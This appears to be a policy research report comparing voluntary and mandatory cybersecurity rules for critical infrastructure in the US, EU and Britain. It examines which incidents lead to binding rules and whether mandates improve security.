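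Congress has also leaned towards voluntary measures. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill under which government and industry would write security practices for telecoms within 18 months of passage. Companies could choose whether to follow them and whether to seek certification from an independent assessor. Cruz contrasted this with "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated". Federal officials were still warning about Salt Typhoon, but some cyber officials worried that public apathy had weakened momentum for rules, according to Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*. Most customers of the hacked phone companies noticed nothing, whereas Colonial's shutdown left drivers without petrol within days.

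### Expiry and reversal

| Mandate | Legal form | How it ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical standards (CFATS) | Regulations under a law with an expiry date | Congress did not renew the law | About 16 years |
| FCC network security ruling | An agency's reading of a 1994 law | A new majority rescinded it | 309 days |
| EPA water memorandum | An agency's reading of its own inspection rules | EPA withdrew it after a court suspended it | 222 days |
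| TSA pipeline directives | Emergency orders that TSA renews about once a year | Still in force | Since May 2021 |
| Grid reliability standards | Standards under a law with no expiry date | Still in force | Since June 2007 |

When a rule has an expiry date, its supporters must act to keep it. Opponents of the grid standards would have to get a repeal through both houses of Congress and past the president, while opponents of CFATS only had to stop a vote for a few days. CFATS lapsed even though it had 409 votes in the House and was based on legislation, which Mitch and colleagues rate as having the strongest legal authority in their comparison of security regimes.

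There is still a reasonable case for expiry dates. They make legislators periodically ask whether a programme works, which GAO's criticisms suggest was a fair question about CFATS, and they can win over members who would refuse a permanent law. Repeated renewals show that the arrangement can last a long time. But the 2023 lapse did not reflect a considered judgement of the programme. The 2015 law that protects companies sharing threat data is in similar trouble because the same senator is holding up its renewal, so an expiry date can endanger a voluntary scheme as easily as a mandate.

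An agency can issue an interpretation quickly because it can skip public comment, and a later majority can drop it almost as quickly. A full regulation takes longer to make, but an agency must normally go through the same public process to repeal it and defend its reasons in court. The FCC's stricter rules on telling customers about data breaches also date from the Biden years, but the commission adopted them as a regulation. They outlasted the change of majority and an appeals court upheld them, though the full court has agreed to rehear the case and could still strike them down (Law360's *FCC Data Breach Reg Can't End-Run Congress, 6th Circ. Told*).

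Legal form does not fully explain why these mandates ended. The commissioners who issued the January ruling had five days left, and a full regulation adopted that late would also have been vulnerable, because Congress can cancel recent regulations by simple majority. The carriers had opposed their mandate from the start, and the new administration preferred lighter rules. The chemical industry supported its mandate, which still ended when it reached its expiry date.

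## Europe and Britain: mandates adopted without a disaster

The EU made cyber security compulsory for essential services in 2016, and Britain passed a law in 2022 setting minimum security rules for smart home devices. Both had tried voluntary schemes first, and neither acted within weeks of an attack, as TSA did after Colonial. These cases count against the second premise of the common argument, that a visible failure creates the demand for rules. The British government relied instead on evidence that few manufacturers were doing what it had asked.

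### A partnership for European telecoms

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up the European Public-Private Partnership for Resilience (EP3R) in 2009. Telecoms companies, equipment makers and national regulators were to share information, discuss baseline security requirements and promote good practice. Members were not paid for their time.

*EP3R 2010-2013* (Dupré 2014) assessed the scheme for ENISA, the EU cyber security agency that ran it. Only 23 percent of the organisations that answered Dupré's questionnaire had taken part. When he asked what had kept organisations out, 63 percent of the answers were that nobody had properly explained the scheme's aims. Many of the largest companies were missing, which made it less attractive to smaller ones. Membership kept changing, and newcomers inherited topics they had not chosen. In 2012 EP3R replaced its working groups with small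 task forces, but it closed in April 2013, before the change could show results. All the participants said EP3R had no way to enforce what it agreed.

Participants generally found the results "partially satisfactory". ENISA's *Conclusion for the European Public-Private Partnership (PPP) for Resilience scheme*, a short summary of the same study, omits that verdict and describes the scheme as appropriate for complex cooperation problems. *Beyond “Complacency and Panic”* (Michels and Walden, 2020) adds that members had trouble sharing confidential information. This may have limited what they told one another, but no questionnaire respondent gave it as a reason for staying out of the scheme.

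Dupré measured attendance and satisfaction, so his study cannot show how well telecoms companies protected their networks. It is evidence that the partnership was weak, but only indirect evidence of a gap in network security.

### The 2016 directive and its replacement

The Commission proposed a binding law in February 2013, two months before EP3R closed and 21 months before Dupré's assessment appeared. The assessment therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, although officials may already have known that the partnership was struggling.

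The Commission argued that a purely voluntary approach had left protection uneven across Europe. Its impact assessment compared three options: carrying on as before, regulating, and combining voluntary cooperation between governments with binding rules for companies. The Commission chose regulation. A 2009 reform had already required telecoms operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents, so the Commission was partly extending an existing mandate to other sectors.

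The EU also had a reason to legislate that did not depend on any attack. Much of its power comes from its responsibility for the single market, and companies working in several countries faced different rules in each. Dupré noted that these differences cost companies money and recommended common European requirements.

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Directive became law in July 2016, more than three years after it was proposed. It covered operators of essential services in seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Michels and Walden divide its requirements into two kinds. Operators had to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and they had to report serious incidents. Each EU country wrote the directive into its own law, decided which operators were covered and set the penalties.

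Leaving those choices to each country led to uneven coverage. A 2019 Commission review found that some governments had named about 20 operators and one had named more than 10,000. The reporting duty was also narrow. It covered only incidents that interrupted the service, so a break-in by a hacker who then waited could go unreported, as The Record's *UK sets out new cyber reporting requirements for critical infrastructure* explained.

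NIS2 replaced the directive in December 2022. It covers most medium-sized and large companies in 18 sectors, so governments no longer select most of the covered companies themselves, and companies must report a wider range of incidents. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2020, three days after the discovery of a Russian spying campaign that used software from the company SolarWinds. Officials must have drafted the proposal earlier, so that campaign did not cause it either. According to The Record, only seven of the 27 member states had put NIS2 into national law by the spring of 2025, about six months after the deadline.

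### Britain's code for connected devices

Many internet-connected televisions, baby monitors and doorbells go on sale with poor security. In a strategy published on 1 November 2016, the British government set a target for most new online products and services to be "secure by default" by 2021. It then spent more than a year consulting companies, academics and consumer groups.

On 14 October 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines. It asked manufacturers to start with three:

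1. Give each device its own password, so that thousands do not share a factory setting such as "admin".
2. Publish a contact point where researchers can report security flaws.
3. Keep software updated, and tell buyers how long the updates will last.

DCMS preferred industry to regulate itself but had said it would consider rules if necessary. On 1 May 2019, 199 days after publishing the code, it issued its *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (2019), which proposed making the code's top three guidelines compulsory. It chose those three because inspectors could test them easily and because requiring all 13 would burden small manufacturers.

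The code had been out for only about half a year by May 2019, so a manufacturer that began redesigning a product when it appeared might not have had the new version on sale. DCMS's evidence at that point could show that many devices were insecure, but it could hardly show that the code had failed. The government was firmer in its reply to the consultation, *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things*, where it wrote that "decisive action is needed". It announced in January 2020 that it would legislate.

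### Counting who followed the code

The best evidence comes from the later impact assessment for the new law, DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), which drew on several measures of uptake.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers that publicly pledged to follow the code | 3, or about 1.8 percent | A company could follow the code without pledging |
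| Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | 10 percent in 2018, 13 percent in 2019, 18.9 percent in 2020 | The sample was global, and not every company in it need sell in Britain |
| Products with a default password | 9.9 percent of 253 tested | The testers chose which products to examine |
| Products with a clear statement of how long updates would last | 4 of 253 | The same |

In a 2020 consultation paper, the UK government wrote of "widespread adoption" of the code's guidelines but said change had not been swift enough. Uptake of the second guideline was growing by about 4.5 percentage points a year. At that pace, every manufacturer would have had a reporting channel by about 2038, 17 years after the 2021 target.

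In its most pessimistic forecast of voluntary action, DCMS assumed that only 0.27 percent of new products would meet all three guidelines. It appears to have multiplied the rates for each: 90.1 percent had no default password, 18.9 percent had a reporting channel and 1.6 percent had a stated update period. Multiplying them treats the three as unrelated, but a company that takes one precaution is probably more likely to take the others. The true share was therefore probably higher, though it could not have exceeded the 1.6 percent with a stated update period.

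These counts helped decide the policy. DCMS compared a voluntary security label with a compulsory minimum standard. In its central forecast, it assumed that only the 1.8 percent of manufacturers that had pledged to follow the code would use the label. It estimated a net benefit over ten years of £3.7 million for the label and £6.8 billion for the compulsory standard.

The larger figure depends heavily on the assumption that the standard would halve cyber crime involving these devices. But if benefits rise in proportion to the crime prevented, a reduction of about 1.5 percent would have covered the £212 million cost. The worst case for the standard, a gain of £379 million, was better than the best case for the label, a gain of £140 million.

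DCMS also explained why the market had not solved the problem. A hacked camera usually keeps working, so its owner may never notice that criminals are using it to attack somebody else, and the manufacturer doesn't pay for the damage. Buyers cannot easily judge a device's security. In a survey of 6,482 people, 72 percent of those who did not rank security among their main concerns said they had expected it to be built in. Chung had made a similar argument about infrastructure, where the owner bears only part of the cost of a failure.

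### The 2022 Act

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the device rules took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. They require unique passwords, a contact point for reporting flaws and a stated period for security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

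The law requires less than the code recommended. It made the three most easily tested guidelines mandatory and left the other ten optional, though DCMS had said in 2019 that it intended to add more requirements over time. Manufacturers must tell buyers how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period.

Many manufacturers worldwide still do not follow the second rule. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2022* (IoT Security Foundation, 2023) reported that 27.11 percent offered a way to report flaws by 2022. Moor (2026), the foundation's managing director, put the figure at 40.53 percent of 491 manufacturers in 2025, up from 35.59 percent a year earlier. IoT Insider credited the British law with many of the recent improvements. But the share had been growing at nearly the same rate before the law took effect, so it is hard to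 tell how much the law contributed.

### Estonia, Mirai and WannaCry

Three well-known attacks preceded these laws, and a supporter of the common argument could say that one of them was the real trigger.

In April 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of the country's ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. The attacks plausibly helped to start the European effort, and they were the obvious example of the threat named in the title of the Commission's 2009 plan, *Protecting Europe from large scale cyber-attacks and disruptions*. But the plan created a voluntary partnership, EP3R, and binding duties for the seven sectors reached companies only in 2018.

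Mirai was malicious software that searched the internet for devices, tried common factory usernames and passwords on them, and took over any that accepted one. On 21 October 2016 its operators used roughly 100,000 devices to overwhelm Dyn, an American company that helps browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and others went offline. Britain's "secure by default" target came 11 days later, too soon for Mirai to have inspired it. But DCMS repeatedly cited Mirai when it argued for rules, and the ban on shared passwords is aimed at the weakness Mirai exploited.

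The Mirai attack helped move the British government from doing little to asking industry for better security, but it did not trigger the mandate. Officials decided to require better security more than two years later, when they judged that the request had achieved too little. Mirai did most of its damage to American companies, but Congress responded with a 2020 law that covers only devices bought by federal agencies.

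WannaCry is the weakest candidate for a disaster that prompted these mandates. The ransomware spread worldwide in May 2017 and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, but the EU had adopted the NIS Directive ten months earlier. It infected Windows computers rather than smart devices, so it had little bearing on the device code. At most, it may have encouraged British officials to take the directive seriously when they wrote it into national law in 2018.

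All three attacks probably made cyber security easier to discuss in parliaments and ministries. The mandates therefore had no immediate trigger, but they did follow earlier attacks.

### The resilience bill

Britain did not keep up with the EU after leaving it. Its 2018 rules still followed the original NIS Directive, and in 2022 the government described them as updated before it had introduced the law needed to change them.

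The next government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would cover data centres and companies that run other organisations' computer systems. Companies would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and send a full report within 72 hours, even if the service had not yet failed. In an emergency, ministers could order a company to act to protect national security, a power somewhat like TSA's security directives.

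This bill fits the trigger premise better than the device law does. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Ian Murray, the minister who opened the main Commons debate in January 2026, began with a criminal attack in south-east London on 3 June 2024. The target was Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests, and hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. The government announced the bill six weeks later. But ministers had first promised to update the rules two years before the attack, so it helped to revive an existing plan. An election in July 2024 had also brought a new party to power.

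The bill was still not law in early December 2026. MPs completed their main debates on 16 June, and in October the government added an amendment on cyber incidents involving AI (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

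### What made it possible

Measurement mattered in Britain, but it is not enough on its own. DCMS counted how many manufacturers followed its code and could draft the bill to close the gap it found. GAO had also measured the weaknesses of the American pipeline programme, but it can only make recommendations.

Without the 2021 target, a rise from 10 to 18.9 percent in two years might have looked like steady progress. DCMS had also warned manufacturers that it might regulate, which made it harder for them to complain that the rules were a surprise. The warning produced little compliance, perhaps because companies doubted it or because waiting for the likely rules would cost them little.

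Both governments could also count on getting a bill considered. A British government with a majority in the Commons usually controls the timetable, and the device bill took about a year. The European Commission has the right to propose laws, and it has since used that right for general-purpose AI. Even so, the NIS Directive took 41 months from proposal to adoption, while Congress passed the American grid law within two years of a blackout.

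The device law's modest requirements probably also helped it pass. DCMS had dropped ten of the 13 guidelines, and the ministerial statement *Regulating Consumer Connected Product Cyber Security* (UK Parliament, 2021) reported wide support for regulation. Without a crisis, a government may have to settle for rules that few companies oppose, although one law does not establish that.

Low uptake does not always lead to a mandate, even in Britain. Cyber Essentials, a certificate for companies that take basic precautions, has existed since 2014. Only a small share of British companies hold it, yet it remains voluntary for most companies. In September 2026, while the resilience bill was still before Parliament, ministers were inviting businesses to sign a new voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge (DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026)).

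## Which events force the switch

The second premise of the common argument, that a visible failure makes government regulate, fits only some cases. A mandate followed the Colonial Pipeline shutdown within three weeks, but none has so far followed the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, and Britain regulated smart devices without a crisis of its own. The premise is useful for prediction only if we know which failures lead to mandates and why.

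### Triggers, warnings, near misses and pretexts

A trigger event is a failure or attack that happened before officials decided to impose the mandate and caused that decision. Without it, they would have kept the voluntary arrangement for at least some years longer.

A warning is only information that a failure could happen, such as GAO's 2018 audit of pipeline security. A near miss is a failure or attack that stops short of serious harm, but it can still be a trigger. The shooting at the Metcalf substation, which caused no major blackout, was both. A pretext is an event that officials cite for a rule they had already decided on. The European Commission proposed NIS2 three days after the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign, so an official who credited SolarWinds for the proposal would have been using it as a pretext.

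The best evidence of what officials would have done without an event is usually what they were doing just before it. By that test, the Colonial Pipeline attack triggered the switch to mandates, since TSA was still pursuing a voluntary review weeks earlier. The 2003 blackout was a trigger only if Congress would otherwise have kept failing to pass the grid bill it already had.

If a trigger is defined as whatever event led to a mandate, analysts can identify one only in hindsight. The claim that triggers lead to mandates is then true by definition and has no predictive value. To forecast mandates, analysts need a description of triggers that they can check on the day of an event, before any government has responded.

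### Policy windows and focusing events

The best-known account of how events change policy comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon described three streams of activity. In the first, problems compete for officials' attention. In the second, experts and advocates develop policies and offer them as solutions. The third is politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public will accept. When the streams come together, a window opens for a time and advocates can get a proposal through.

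Officials learn about problems from statistics, from evaluations of existing programmes, and from focusing events such as disasters. Kingdon thought problems often needed "a little push" from a focusing event. The British device law is a partial exception, since much of the push came from counts of how few manufacturers followed the code.

Kingdon's three streams of problem, policy and politics describe the American cases well. In May 2021 the fuel shortage was the problem, TSA already had its guidelines, and the new administration wanted stronger cyber security. After the 2003 blackout, Congress had a problem and a bill, but the politics did not favor passage for another two years. In telecoms, the politics changed five days after the FCC's ruling. The scheme is less useful for prediction, because an analyst can usually find all three streams once a law has passed.

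Kingdon's idea of a focusing event was loose enough to include a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, narrowed it in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland (2018) still argued that Kingdon's version was too broad.

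The blackout and the Colonial shutdown have all these features, but Salt Typhoon was an intrusion that most customers never noticed. After the Metcalf shooting, FERC did not order a new standard until a newspaper had made the attack widely known, which supports Birkland's point about people learning of an event at the same time.

Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much force one will have. *After Disaster*, his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, describes failures to change policy as well as successes. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event usually doesn't open a policy window, and that windows more often follow accumulated experience. They list four things that give an event more force: suddenness, severity, how people frame its cause, and the laws and agencies already in place.

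DeLeo and colleagues give contrasting examples. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side rushes to promote its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also caution that a new law may only send more money to existing programmes, which is close to what the Senate's 2026 water bill does with its training and grants.

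### The 1938 drug law and an earlier poisoning

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, say scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the version they quote, a dramatic event reveals the dangers of an unregulated market, and the outcry pushes politicians to act. Their examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, the Bhopal gas leak, and the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused over several years. If events this varied all count, nearly all laws will have a crisis somewhere in their past.

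Carpenter and Sin study the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Its maker had dissolved an early antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The law at the time did not require anyone to test a medicine for toxicity before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the new act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. It required proof of safety before a new drug went on sale. *Elixirs, diluents* (1995) describes the act as Congress's reaction to the disaster.

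The Food and Drug Administration's account, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), is less dramatic. Most people involved had long agreed that the existing 1906 law was obsolete, and senators held hearings on a replacement as early as December 1933. By 1937 Congress had resolved most of the arguments, but the bill had stalled. In that account, the deaths "hastened final enactment". They probably explain the law's timing and its requirement for proof of safety better than they explain why there was a law at all.

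An earlier poisoning had injured far more people without changing policy. In 1930, during Prohibition, thousands of Americans drank a ginger extract for its alcohol, and a toxic additive left many partly paralysed. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* records that an association of victims claimed 30,000 members and unsuccessfully sought federal compensation. Two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation, and one later went to prison. The FDA could not require safety testing in either 1930 or 1937.

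Neighbours blamed the paralysed drinkers for their own condition, and some of the drinkers agreed. A child whose doctor had prescribed the elixir would have been hard to blame. But Congress also had no reform bill before it in 1930, so the comparison cannot show whether it later acted because the victims were more sympathetic or because a bill was ready.

### Health care after Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare processes insurance claims and payments for much of American medicine. A ransomware attack on the company in February 2024 disrupted the health system for months and exposed the data of 190 million people. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the hackers had entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

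Health care already had a mandate, the Security Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in 2003 under the health privacy law HIPAA. It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect electronic patient records. In January 2025, 320 days after the attack began, HHS proposed a much stricter version that would require encryption, multifactor authentication and dividing networks into separate zones. HHS had announced in December 2023, two months before the attack, that it would update the rule, so the attack at most sped up the change.

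The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) sets out the main complaints from the viewpoint of companies that make electronic health records. HHS had estimated that an annual compliance audit would take two hours. The association calculated that complying with the whole rule would take a single developer more than 12,700 hours. It also objected to the 180-day deadline for most requirements and wanted at least 18 months for the hardest. These estimates come from an interested party, but the association accepted that the old rule needed an update.

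HHS had planned to finish the Security Rule in May 2026 but has since moved it to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. A separate HHS rule on health privacy took five years, 11 months and six days to go from proposal to final rule, according to *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026). At that pace, HHS would finish the Security Rule in December 2030.

Congress has moved further than HHS toward a mandate but has not enacted one. The Senate passed the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act by unanimous consent around the start of October 2026. The bill would make HHS require minimum protections such as multifactor authentication and would provide grants to help pay for them (Greig (2026), in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*). The American Hospital Association supported it but asked whether the rules would cover outside vendors, as Change Healthcare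 was for most hospitals. House leaders did not answer Greig's questions about the bill, and there was no sign of a House vote by early December.

Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden had reintroduced a stricter bill in September. It would set mandatory minimum standards for providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their claims (Gatz 2026, *Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity*), and give hospitals $1.3 billion to meet them (Muoio 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*). In October the administration began a pilot programme of free cyber security help for rural hospitals (Geller 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). Nearly three years after the attack, the main new federal measure in force was voluntary.

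### The incident-reporting law

President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, 312 days after Colonial found the ransom note. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to SolarWinds and Colonial, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it seem more urgent. SolarWinds was an especially good argument for the law because the security company that discovered the campaign had no general duty to report it and chose to tell the public and the government.

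Once CISA's detailed rule takes effect, the law will require owners of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline, and said in July 2026 that it expected to finish by September. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule, and the law firm Wiley Rein told readers the review was their last chance to comment.

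Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. On 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed form and encouraged everyone else to use it voluntarily. Congress had voted to make reporting compulsory more than four and a half years earlier.

### Twelve events compared

The table lists events by how quickly a binding rule followed, fastest first, with those that have not yet led to one at the end. Several entries are judgements, especially those on opposition and on whether a text was ready.

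| Event | Public felt the harm | Missing practice was the plain cause | Standing authority | Text ready | Organised opposition | Time to a binding rule | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial shutdown, 2021 | Yes | Unknown when TSA acted | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the attack | 21 days | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mostly as fear | Partly | Yes | Partly | Some | Months | Largely |
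| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | No | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | About 4 months | No |
| Elixir deaths, 1937 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a stalled bill | Mostly settled | About 8 months | Yes |
| Metcalf shooting, 2013 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Some | 19 months | Yes |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Partly | Yes | 25 months | No |
| Grid blackout, 2003 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a stalled bill | Little | 46 months | Yes |
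| September 11 attacks (chemical plants) | Yes, but not from chemicals | No | No | Partly, an industry code | Some | Over 5 years | No |
| Mirai, 2016 (British devices) | Briefly | Yes | No | No | Little | 7½ years | Yes |
| SolarWinds and Colonial (incident reporting) | From Colonial only | No | No | No | Yes | None after 5½ years | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None after 32 months | Only the older, looser rule |
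| Water attacks, July 2026 | Locally | Yes | No | Yes, bills | Some | None after 4 months | No |

The delays are easier to explain when split into the time government took to obtain legal power and the time it then took to produce a binding rule. The figures below are in days, and the two unfinished cases are counted up to 10 November 2026.

| Case | Event to legal power | Legal power to binding rule | Total |
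|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Metcalf | 0 | 583 | 583 |
| Grid blackout | 725 | About 680 | About 1,400 |
| Incident reporting, from Colonial | 312 | 1,701 so far | 2,013 so far |
| Change Healthcare | 0 | 993 so far | 993 so far |

The grid took about 67 times as long as pipelines to get a binding mandate. Obtaining legal authority accounts for roughly half of the grid's delay but only about 15 percent of the delay in incident reporting. CISA has spent the rest of the incident reporting delay on ordinary rulemaking steps that TSA's emergency authority let it skip. HHS already had legal authority on the day of the Change Healthcare attack and still has no new rule.

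### Conditions and their exceptions

A rule seems to need clear legal authority to last. EPA and the FCC relied on disputed readings of older laws, and their rules were both gone within a year. Every rule in the table that is still in force rests on authority that was already well established or that legislators had newly granted. But clear authority is not sufficient, since TSA had it for nearly twenty years before using it on pipelines, and the chemical standards had it until Congress let it expire.

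Officials also have to want the rule, which is nearly true by definition unless one measures their willingness before the event. Political party is only a rough guide to that willingness. President Bush, a Republican, signed the grid law, and the second Trump administration renewed TSA's pipeline directives, but its FCC withdrew the telecoms ruling.

Mandates come faster when their text already exists. TSA based its first directive on its own guidelines, and the 1938 act was already a bill. After Metcalf, FERC had no draft, but NERC wrote one in 90 days once it had a deadline. After the blackout, Congress needed two years even though the text existed. A ready text helps most when someone can adopt it without bargaining over other subjects.

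Organised opposition mattered most where an agency's legal authority was weak. States and water associations stopped EPA in court, and the FCC adopted the carriers' objections as part of its reasons for dropping its ruling. The pipeline industry also opposed regulation, but TSA had enough authority to act anyway. Opposition can also slow an agency whose authority is undisputed, as the comments on the HHS rule suggest. Rules can lapse even without industry opposition, as the chemical standards did although the regulated companies wanted them to continue.

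The harm people felt had less effect on whether new rules followed than is commonly argued. The Change Healthcare attack disrupted care across the country for months but produced no new rule. The Metcalf attack led to a new standard even though it caused no blackout. The Moore County gunfire cut off customers' power, but it led only to revisions of that standard. Visible harm probably helps an issue reach the agenda, and it may be why TSA acted within weeks, but it does not get a rule through the later stages.

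How quickly a mandate follows seems to depend even less on whether the missing practice clearly caused the event. TSA issued its first directive before anyone had publicly explained how the hackers got into Colonial's network. A clear cause does shape the content of the rules. The drug law required proof of safety, and Britain banned the shared passwords that Mirai had exploited.

### Counting the incidents that changed nothing

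Twelve cases are too few to settle which events force the switch. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so some pattern was bound to appear. Most of the cases are American, Colonial counts twice, and most were included because a mandate followed. Working backwards from mandates will turn up a disaster behind most of them, but that is little evidence of how often disasters lead to mandates.

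To correct for this, a researcher would have to choose the incidents without looking at what governments did next:

1. Set a threshold in advance, such as a number of people without service or a cost in dollars.
2. List every incident in a sector that crossed it over a fixed period, including the forgotten ones.
3. Record whether a new binding rule followed within a fixed time, say four years, and whether it was still in force later.
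4. Do the same for periods without an incident, and compare the two rates.

A rough version is possible with American infrastructure incidents since 2003. Three led to binding rules that are still in force: the blackout, Metcalf and Colonial. Two preceded rules that ended, namely Oldsmar and Salt Typhoon. Nine have produced no new binding rule for infrastructure owners:

- the intrusions into gas pipeline companies that began in 2011
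- the forced shutdown of five oil pipelines in 2016
- SolarWinds
- the Moore County shootings
- the Aliquippa water attack
- the Muleshoe water attack
- the attack on American Water's billing
- Change Healthcare
- the July 2026 water attacks

That makes three lasting rules from 14 incidents, or 21 percent, and five rules of any kind, or 36 percent.

Some of the nine incidents are recent and may still lead to rules. The grid's mandate took 46 months, so it is fairer to count only incidents at least that old. Eight incidents are, and three of them (38 percent) led to rules still in force. Even that share is probably too high, because these incidents were prominent enough to attract reporters or auditors.

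The fourth step matters because incidents are now so common that one will often precede a new rule by chance. The list contains five attacks or suspected attacks on water systems between February 2021 and December 2026, or about 0.86 a year. If such incidents arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any two-year period is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 2), or about 82 percent. Even if EPA had issued a water rule on a date chosen at random, a historian would probably have found an incident to credit for it.

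Nobody can yet carry out the second step properly. Most private companies can still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack, so the public record mainly contains incidents that caused visible disruption or that someone decided to disclose. Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, its reports could give government researchers a much more complete list.

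## Whether mandates improved security

Governments impose security mandates to reduce successful attacks, but there is very little direct evidence on whether the mandates do so. Research comparing several sectors mostly measures intermediate outcomes, such as whether firms cooperate with officials or follow the rules. Regulatory pressure does seem to change what firms do, especially when an independent party checks on them. Industry groups argue that much of the resulting activity is wasted, and they are right on some points.

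### Interviews across sectors

In *An Improvised Patchwork* (2021), MIT political scientists Atkins and Lawson asked how well the American partnership model had worked in different sectors. They interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior company managers and studied public documents. They judged success qualitatively, by how well the approach was working in practice, rather than by counting attacks.

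Results varied considerably. The best predictors of success were regulatory pressure and the kind of threat that cyber attacks posed to a firm's own operations. One would expect the second from Chung's reasoning about who bears the losses from a failure.

The second predictor supports the case for mandates, though firms can feel regulatory pressure before any rule exists. That pressure is not always enough. British device makers knew for years that rules might come, and most still ignored the voluntary code.

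Competition within an industry also affected how well partnerships worked. Partnerships were better when the lead agency knew its sector well, understood cyber security and had resources to help firms. TSA's pipeline branch was poorly equipped for this in 2014, when it had one employee and no cyber specialist.

Interviews are better evidence of how a decision came about than of whether a network became safer. A manager can explain that a budget request succeeded because an audit was coming, which a public document would rarely record. But officials have programmes to defend, managers may resent their regulators, and neither may know about an intruder who is still inside the network. With at most 16 official sectors to compare, a "predictor" here is a pattern the researchers noticed, not a measured statistical effect. The two predictors may also occur together, since governments tend to regulate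 companies whose failure would do visible harm.

The study first appeared in January 2021, four months before the Colonial attack, so it could not cover TSA's pipeline directives. *Cooperation amidst competition*, a separate paper by Atkins and Lawson, found considerable gaps even in finance, a heavily regulated sector with a good reputation for security.

### The case against checklists

The Internet Security Alliance (ISA), a trade group whose board draws on nearly every critical industry, has argued in unusual detail against the way governments write cybersecurity rules. Its president, Larry Clinton, accepts that regulated industries will need some rules but objects to the usual model, in which an agency sets requirements, audits companies against them and punishes failures.

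*Introduction by ISA President Larry Clinton* cites a comparison of 13 sectors by the research firm ESI ThoughtLab as evidence that regulated sectors do no better than others. Health care came 11th for losses relative to revenue, and fewer than half of its institutions had a plan for recovering from a cyber incident. Finance ranked in the middle on losses. The lightly regulated technology, car and manufacturing sectors often ranked above both.

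This ranking cannot show how health care would have fared without its rules. Governments regulate sectors that hold sensitive records or whose failures can hurt people, and criminals attack them for the same reasons, so regulated sectors might well suffer more even if the rules worked. Clinton also says that regulation raises spending without necessarily raising security, but his own figures fit the spending claim poorly. Finance and health care are both heavily regulated, yet finance ranked first for plans to spend more and health care ranked last.

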